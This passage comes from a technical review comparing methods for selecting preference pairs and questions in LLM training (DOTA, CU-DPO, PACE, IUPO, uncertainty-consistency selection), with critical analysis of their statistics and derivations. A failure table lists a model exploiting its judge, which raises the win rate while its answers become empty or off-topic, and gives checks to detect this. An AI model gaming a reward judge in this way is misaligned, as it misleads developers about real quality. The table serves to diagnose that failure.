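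| Model | Questions used | Compute (exaFLOPs) | Nine objective benchmarks | Four open-ended benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Random 30% | 1.76 | 42.9 | 69.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | DOTA, 30% | 1.88 | 45.6 | 72.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | All | 6.31 | 45.8 | 73.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | Random 30% | 3.29 | 49.4 | 69.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | DOTA, 30% | 3.42 | 52.6 | 73.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | All | 10.95 | 52.9 | 72.7 |

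On average over three runs, DOTA nearly matched training on all the questions with less than a third of the compute, and it clearly beat random selection while using 4 to 7% more compute. A reward model supplied the labels at almost no cost, so the method saved on generation and training. It might also save human labels, but the paper gives no curve showing how many labels random selection would need to match it.

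The experiments have to justify the score, because its derivation has a gap. The derivation shows that the size of a DPO update depends on how quickly the log ratio changes with the weights, but then uses the ratio itself to measure that rate. The score is also a sum over tokens, so it favours questions on which the longer answer won. If every token has a log probability of −0.5, a 300-token winner and a 100-token loser give a score of 100, even though the two answers are equally probable per token.

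### Failures and how to detect them

| Failure | Symptom | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The batch repeats itself | Few distinct prompts among the chosen pairs | Compare with random choice at one pair per prompt |
| The chosen pairs are coin tosses | Accuracy stays flat as labels accumulate | Get two independent verdicts on 50 chosen pairs |
| The model already knows the answers | Win rate against the starting model stays near 50% | Count how often the judge contradicts the model's prediction |
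| The model exploits the judge | Win rate rises while answers become empty or off-topic | Use a second judge, answer lengths and standard benchmarks |
| Selection exposes the judge's bias | The judge agrees with people on random pairs but not on chosen ones | Get human labels on a sample of both |
| Extra data or training causes the gain | The active method trains on more pairs | Give random choice the same extra pairs and steps |
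| The gain is luck | The ranking of methods changes between seeds | Add seeds and keep the settings fixed |
| Overhead cancels the saving | The judge is cheap and most answers go unused | Calculate the net saving at the planned budget |

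## Results on mathematical reasoning

A program can check the final answer to a maths problem, so researchers can measure progress without a judge. But preference labels add most where a program can't check the work, and most maths benchmarks don't score proofs, partial credit or the clarity of an explanation. This limits what these benchmarks can show about preference labels. If training taught a model to explain its solutions better without changing its final answers, its accuracy would stay the same.

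### Graded utilities on three problem sets

Mohsin and colleagues tested CU-DPO, the method that trains on graded utilities, on the widest range of models. They took 150 training problems from each of three collections: DeepMath (hard problems with checkable answers), HARDMath2 (graduate-level applied mathematics) and ProofNet (undergraduate theorems to prove). They tested on another 150 from each. The table gives Pass@1, the percentage of problems a model solves with a single answer, averaged over the three collections. Ordinary DPO uses right-or-wrong labels, and "first phase" means the part of CU-DPO that trains only the choice of strategy.

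| Model | Parameters | Before training | Ordinary DPO | First phase | Full CU-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 8 billion | 48.3 | 49.3 | 49.2 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 45.4 | 46.5 | 46.1 | 51.5 |
| Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | 20.5 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 26.8 |
| Gemma-2 | 9 billion | 17.9 | 18.8 | 18.4 | 23.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | about 47 billion | 14.9 | 15.7 | 15.2 | 20.7 |
| Llama-3 | 8 billion | 10.9 | 11.7 | 11.3 | 16.9 |
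| Mistral | 7 billion | 7.8 | 8.5 | 8.0 | 13.7 |

CU-DPO raised accuracy by an average of 6.0 points over the starting model and 5.1 points over ordinary DPO. Gains over the starting model ranged from 5.3 points to 6.6 points, with the largest for DeepSeek-R1 on HARDMath2. Step-DPO, which labels individual solution steps, raised accuracy by 1.6 to 2.6 points on its own and added about 2.0 points when applied after CU-DPO.

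These gains are strangely similar in size. Mistral rose from 3.8 to 9.2% on ProofNet, while DeepSeek-R1, which started at 64.2% on DeepMath, gained almost the same number of points. The reported accuracies also don't fit the stated test size. With 150 problems and one fixed answer to each, every accuracy should be a multiple of two thirds of a point, but 20 of the 21 starting figures are not. The test sets may have been larger, or the grading finer. Elsewhere in the paper, experts rated ProofNet solutions from 1 to 5 because proofs have no final answer to check, so the ProofNet accuracies depend on some further judgement of what counts as correct.

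The significance tests are also weaker than they look. Mohsin and colleagues report a p-value below 0.0001 for all 21 comparisons with ordinary DPO. But with only three training runs per setting, even their largest test statistic (18.64) gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.003, which is above their corrected threshold of 0.0024. The gains are still large compared with the variation between training runs, which was 0.3 to 0.5 points. An independent replication would be more informative than further statistics on the same runs.

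The comparison with ordinary DPO changes several things at once, including the scores, the repaired solutions and the choice of pairs. It has no baseline that uses random pairs from the same pool of scored solutions, so we cannot tell how much the choice of pairs contributed.

### Choosing a strategy hardly changed accuracy

Mohsin and colleagues also tested how well models choose among the eight solution strategies. A choice counted as correct if it matched the strategy whose solution the judge had scored highest. Chance accuracy was 12.5%. Eight models (the seven above and DeepSeek-Math, with 7 billion parameters) chose correctly 35 to 46% of the time before training and 68 to 78% after the first phase.

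Better choices barely improved the models' ability to solve math problems. The first phase raised accuracy by 0.5 points on average and lowered it in 6 of 21 cases. For every model, accuracy after this phase was slightly lower than with ordinary DPO.

DeepSeek-R1's gain of 1.9 points on DeepMath is surprisingly small. On the DeepMath training problems, the judge's favourite strategy led to a right answer 68.7% of the time, compared with 51.2% for the other strategies. If the strategy itself caused this 17.5-point difference, choosing the favourite 76% of the time instead of 44% should have added about 5.6 points. The likely explanation is that the judge's favourite is partly a matter of luck, because there is only one solution per strategy.

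Another experiment supports this. The untrained DeepSeek-R1 averaged 61.0% on DeepMath across four strategies when Mohsin and colleagues told it which strategy the judge preferred, compared with 64.2% when they did not.

The CU-DPO paper still describes strategy choice as the main bottleneck, because CU-DPO gained 10.4 points on problems where the strategies' scores differed widely and 6.2 points on the others. But this analysis splits the 450 training problems, so the models had already trained on both groups. Nearly all of the gain on new problems came with the second phase, which mixes repaired solutions with comparisons across strategies.

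### Transfer to other problems

Gains were smaller on problems from other sources. Across the seven models, CU-DPO raised accuracy by an average of 2.0 points on GSM8K, 3.5 on MATH-500 (500 problems from the MATH benchmark) and 0.2 on the university-level U-MATH. Accuracy fell in six of the 21 model-benchmark pairs, four of them on U-MATH, where no model scored above 7% before CU-DPO.

Self-consistency is a useful comparison because it needs no training. It samples eight solutions and takes the most common final answer. On the three models tested, CU-DPO beat it by 0.8 to 1.3 points on DeepMath and HARDMath2 but lost to it by 0.8 to 2.1 points on GSM8K. A trained model generates one solution per question instead of eight, which saves computation if it will answer many questions. For a few hundred questions, sampling would take less work than collecting and scoring the training data.

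Absolute scores depend heavily on the test setup. Before training, Qwen3-8B scored 56.2% on MATH-500 in these experiments but 81.2% in *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026). Llama-3.1-8B scored higher in these experiments, at 48.3% compared with 29.0%. If a starting score is low because answers are unfinished or badly formatted, training can raise accuracy without improving the reasoning.

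### What a 7-billion-parameter judge can miss

CU-DPO gets its utilities from Qwen 2.5 7B, a model about as large as the ones CU-DPO trains. Qwen's scores have a correlation of 0.85 with solution quality across all 3,600 original solutions, and 0.87 on DeepMath and HARDMath2, where quality means a correct answer. If the scores of correct and incorrect solutions are each normally distributed with the same variance, a single threshold would separate the two groups with about 96% accuracy.

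That correlation is remarkably high for a small judge on problems that are hard for models of its size. One possible reason is that the judge could see the correct answers. When Mohsin and colleagues applied the method to causal reasoning, the correctness score came directly from the answer key. If the same was true in mathematics, much of the correlation would come from the answer key rather than the judge's own ability.

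ProofNet is the better test of what utilities could add beyond a checker. The scores there had a correlation of 0.82 with the experts' ratings, which is encouraging. In the other two collections, a strong correlation with correctness doesn't show whether the judge can rank two correct solutions by the quality of their reasoning.

A judge could also share errors with the models it trains. Qwen3, which is from the same family as the judge, gained 6.1 points, about the same as the other models, so being from the same family had no obvious effect.

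Rao and colleagues provide direct evidence that model judges miss flaws that people notice. They asked people and two language models to reassess solutions that had passed an automatic checker. The table gives the percentage that each judged to be false positives, meaning incorrect solutions that had passed. It groups problems by how many attempts the model needed to produce both a passing and a failing solution.

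| Attempts needed | People | DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32 billion) | Qwen2.5 (72 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28.0% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| 3–4 | 35.0% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| 5–8 | 49.0% | 24.4% | 12.6% |

Qwen2.5-72B found only about a quarter as many false positives as people did, although it is from the same family as CU-DPO's judge and has ten times as many parameters. A small model judge may therefore give high coherence scores to solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning. Such solutions also make every accuracy in this section a weaker measure of reasoning, because the benchmarks would count most of them as correct.

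### Why more samples can bring worse winners

The false-positive rate in the table rises with the number of attempts, and a short calculation explains why. Let $a$ be the chance that a model solves a problem correctly and $e$ the chance that the checker passes a wrong solution. The share of passing solutions that are wrong is then

$$\frac{(1-a)\,e}{a + (1-a)\,e}.$$

With $e = 5\%$, this is 5% for a problem the model solves half the time and 49% for one it solves 5% of the time. The formula doesn't depend on the number of samples $N$, but a larger $N$ raises the overall risk by bringing in hard problems that would have yielded no passing solution, and so no training pair, with fewer samples. Sampling more solutions, suggested earlier as a way for weak models to obtain useful pairs, therefore has a drawback when the checker is imperfect.

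Harder problems also require a larger change to the model. Raising the success rate on a problem from 1/4 to 1/2 requires moving the model by a KL divergence of at least 0.14, and raising it from 1/16 to 1/2 requires at least 0.73. On MATH-500, Rao and colleagues measured a divergence of 0.0031 after training with two samples per problem and 0.0071 with sixteen.

Their alternative, PACE, starts with only two solutions per problem:

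1. If one is right and one is wrong, they form a training pair. If both are right, PACE drops the problem.
2. If both are wrong, the model sees a wrong solution together with the correct answer and rewrites the solution.
3. PACE removes the final answer from the rewritten solution and asks the model to complete it. The rewrite counts only if the model reaches the correct answer again.
4. The rewrite becomes the winner and the original solution the loser.

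The two solutions in a rewritten pair share most of their content, so DPO training can target the error. The table compares the average accuracy, in percent, of PACE and ordinary iterative DPO on five maths benchmarks. Ordinary iterative DPO picks a passing and a failing solution from $N$ samples.

| Model | $N=2$ | $N=4$ | $N=8$ | $N=16$ | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.7 | 21.1 | 20.6 | 20.7 | 22.2 |
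| Qwen3-8B | 56.7 | 56.5 | 56.9 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.7 | 57.5 | 57.3 | 57.8 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 33.7 | 34.5 | 35.5 | 36.3 | 34.1 |

For the two 8-billion-parameter models, using sixteen samples instead of two gave no improvement and took about five times as much processing time. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, was a clear exception. Its accuracy rose with every increase in $N$, and PACE stayed 2.2 points below the best result. When the same model wrote out longer reasoning before answering, accuracy peaked at eight samples and PACE matched the peak. A developer with a very small model should therefore test several sample sizes before settling on two.

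The evidence that false positives cause the plateau is mixed. When Rao and colleagues trained Llama on 5,000 pairs for every $N$, accuracy varied only from 21.3 to 21.4%, so pairs from larger samples did no visible harm. They also replaced 20% of the answer key with zeros. With sixteen samples, the model produced a solution matching the false answer for 28.1% of the corrupted problems, compared with 4.3% for two samples. Yet after four rounds, the model trained with sixteen samples scored 19.1%, while the one trained with two had dropped to 12.7%. PACE reached 20.4%, which supports the correction step more than it supports small samples by themselves.

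PACE outperforms plain DPO with two samples by 0.4 to 0.9 points, but results varied between runs by up to 0.7 points. Its rewriting step also requires the correct answer, so PACE suits problems with an answer key and would need a different source of corrections for proofs.

### Matching two kinds of uncertainty

A developer can choose which questions to train on instead of choosing among solutions. *Learn More with Less* (Yi, Hu and colleagues, ICLR 2026) tested this for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program rewards correct final answers and no judge compares solutions. The study trained with GRPO, the method GPRL builds on.

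They distinguish subjective from objective uncertainty. Subjective uncertainty is how unsure the model is of its own text, which they measure by perplexity: the inverse of the average probability per token, using the geometric mean. An average probability of 0.9 gives a perplexity of 1.1. Objective uncertainty is how often the model's answers are wrong. The two are consistent when right solutions have low perplexity and wrong ones have high perplexity. For one question, the measure is the correlation

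$$r = \frac{\bar U_{\text{right}} - \bar U_{\text{wrong}}}{s}\,\sqrt{q(1-q)},$$

where $\bar U$ is average perplexity, $s$ is its standard deviation over all solutions, and $q$ is the share of solutions that are right. If two right solutions have perplexities of 1.2 and 1.3 and two wrong ones have 1.7 and 1.8, $r$ is −0.98. Swapping the labels gives +0.98. Yi and colleagues select the questions with the lowest $r$. They argue that a right solution the model considers improbable produces a very large update, because training has so much room to raise its probability, and that such updates destabilise training.

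In a pilot test with Qwen2.5-0.5B and 10% of the MATH training questions, perplexity and four other standard rules for choosing questions did about as well as random choice. The main tests used 30% of the questions from GSM8K and MATH, with Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Questions were chosen either once before training or from each batch during training. The table gives the average gain in points over random choice for the three models and two benchmarks.

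| Rule | Needs answers before choosing | Chosen before training | Chosen during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest perplexity | No | −0.4 | +2.6 |
| Highest entropy | No | 0.0 | +2.2 |
| Uncertainty consistency | Yes | +1.2 | +3.5 |

The classic rules thus fail only when questions are chosen before training. When questions were chosen during training, perplexity achieved about three quarters of the new rule's gain, and it beat the new rule for Llama on GSM8K. Choosing questions by consistency during training matched training on all the questions, on average. Part of consistency's advantage over random choice comes from a weak baseline, because random choice did 1.2 points worse during training than before it. Measured against random choice before training, consistency's gain is 2.3 points.

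The version used during training has only eight solutions per question, too few for a reliable correlation. It relies on each solution's advantage $A$, GRPO's rating, which is positive for right solutions and negative for wrong ones when the group contains both:

$$\frac{1}{K}\Big(\sum_{\text{right}} \frac{A}{U} + \gamma \sum_{\text{wrong}} \frac{A}{U}\Big).$$

If all $K$ solutions had the same perplexity $U$, this would simplify to $(1-\gamma)\sqrt{q(1-q)}/U$. It is highest when the model solves the question half the time and zero when its solutions are all right or all wrong. Yi and colleagues got their best results with small values of $\gamma$ such as 0.1, so much of the rule's success may come from choosing questions of medium difficulty. Correctness gives GRPO no training signal when a group's solutions are all right or all wrong. At $\gamma = 1$, the simplified formula no longer depends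 on difficulty. Results at that setting were lower but still above random choice, which suggests that consistency helps too.

On MATH, training on the hardest questions, the 30% that the model most often got wrong, gave results 0.5 to 4.4 points worse than training on randomly chosen questions.

When the label budget is limited, whether a method needs answers to select questions matters more than a one-point gain in accuracy. Yi and colleagues present their method as a way to reduce annotation costs, but it can rank a question only after someone has supplied the answer, so it reduces only the number of questions used for updates. Perplexity can rank questions without answers. With 50 updates, each using 30% of a 256-question batch, it would require answers to at most 3,840 of the 7,500 MATH questions. *Single-Rollout Hidden-State Dynamics for Training-Free RLVR Data Selection* (2026) also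 selects questions without their answers, using the model's hidden states once before any training.

### Weighting uncertain tokens

A method can also use uncertainty to weight the loss without using it to choose training pairs. In *Uncertainty-Aware Iterative Preference Optimization for Enhanced LLM Reasoning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) measure a model's confidence at each token by the gap in probability between its two most likely choices. Their method, IUPO, samples ten solutions per question, checks the answers automatically and builds new pairs in each of three rounds. It then multiplies each token's probability in the DPO loss by this gap and further adjusts the five tokens after an uncertain one.

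The method is meant to control training token by token, but the formula does this only if gradients pass through the confidence gaps. DPO takes the logarithm of the probabilities, so a factor multiplying them becomes an added term. If the program treats the gaps as fixed numbers, they shift the reward gap for the whole pair and leave the relative weight of its tokens unchanged.

The reported 3.6-point improvement over DPO for Llama3-8B is an average over six tests that include code and database queries. A 10.6-point gain on one code benchmark accounts for about half of the improvement, and the maths gains are much smaller.

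| Model | Benchmark | DPO | IUPO, one round | IUPO, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 83.6 | 83.5 | 83.8 |
| Mistral-7B | MATH | 42.3 | 42.2 | 42.8 |
| Llama3-8B | GSM8K | 82.6 | 83.2 | 83.8 |
| Llama3-8B | MATH | 43.5 | 43.9 | 43.9 |

The average maths gain is 0.6 points after three rounds and 0.2 after one round, which is probably the fairer comparison with ordinary DPO. The standard error of a GSM8K score is about 1 point, so these results give little reason to add token weights for mathematics.

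### How the maths results compare

The table lists these results alongside those of the two earlier experiments that compared chosen pairs with random ones on school maths problems. A dash marks a missing result. The Bayesian general preference model constructed earlier has a row of dashes because it is untested. The closest result for a general preference model is GPRL's lead in WildBench's maths and data category, but that result involved neither a posterior nor a choice of pairs.

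| Method | Model size | Label source | What it selects | Calibration measured | Gain over random choice, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CU-DPO | 7 to 9 billion, and 47 billion | 7-billion-parameter judge | Best solution against the rest, then pairs with mixed gaps | – | – |
| PACE | 0.6 to 8 billion | Answer checker | Problems with at least one wrong solution in two | – | – |
| IUPO | 7 and 8 billion | Answer checker | Pairs by the model's current errors | – | – |
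| Uncertainty consistency, during training | 3 to 8 billion | Answer checker | 30% of questions in each batch | – | 3.5 |
| Perplexity, during training | 3 to 8 billion | Answer checker | 30% of questions in each batch | – | 2.6 |
| *CoAct*, expert labels only | 8 billion | GPT-5 with correct answers | Doubtful pairs and unfamiliar confident ones | – | 1.8 on GSM8K, −0.1 on MATH |
| *ActiveUltraFeedback*, DRTS | 8 billion | 235-billion-parameter judge | Pairs with a wide gap in quality | – | 3.1 on GSM8K, or −0.5 with the Tulu 3 prompts |
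| Bayesian general preference model | – | – | – | – | – |
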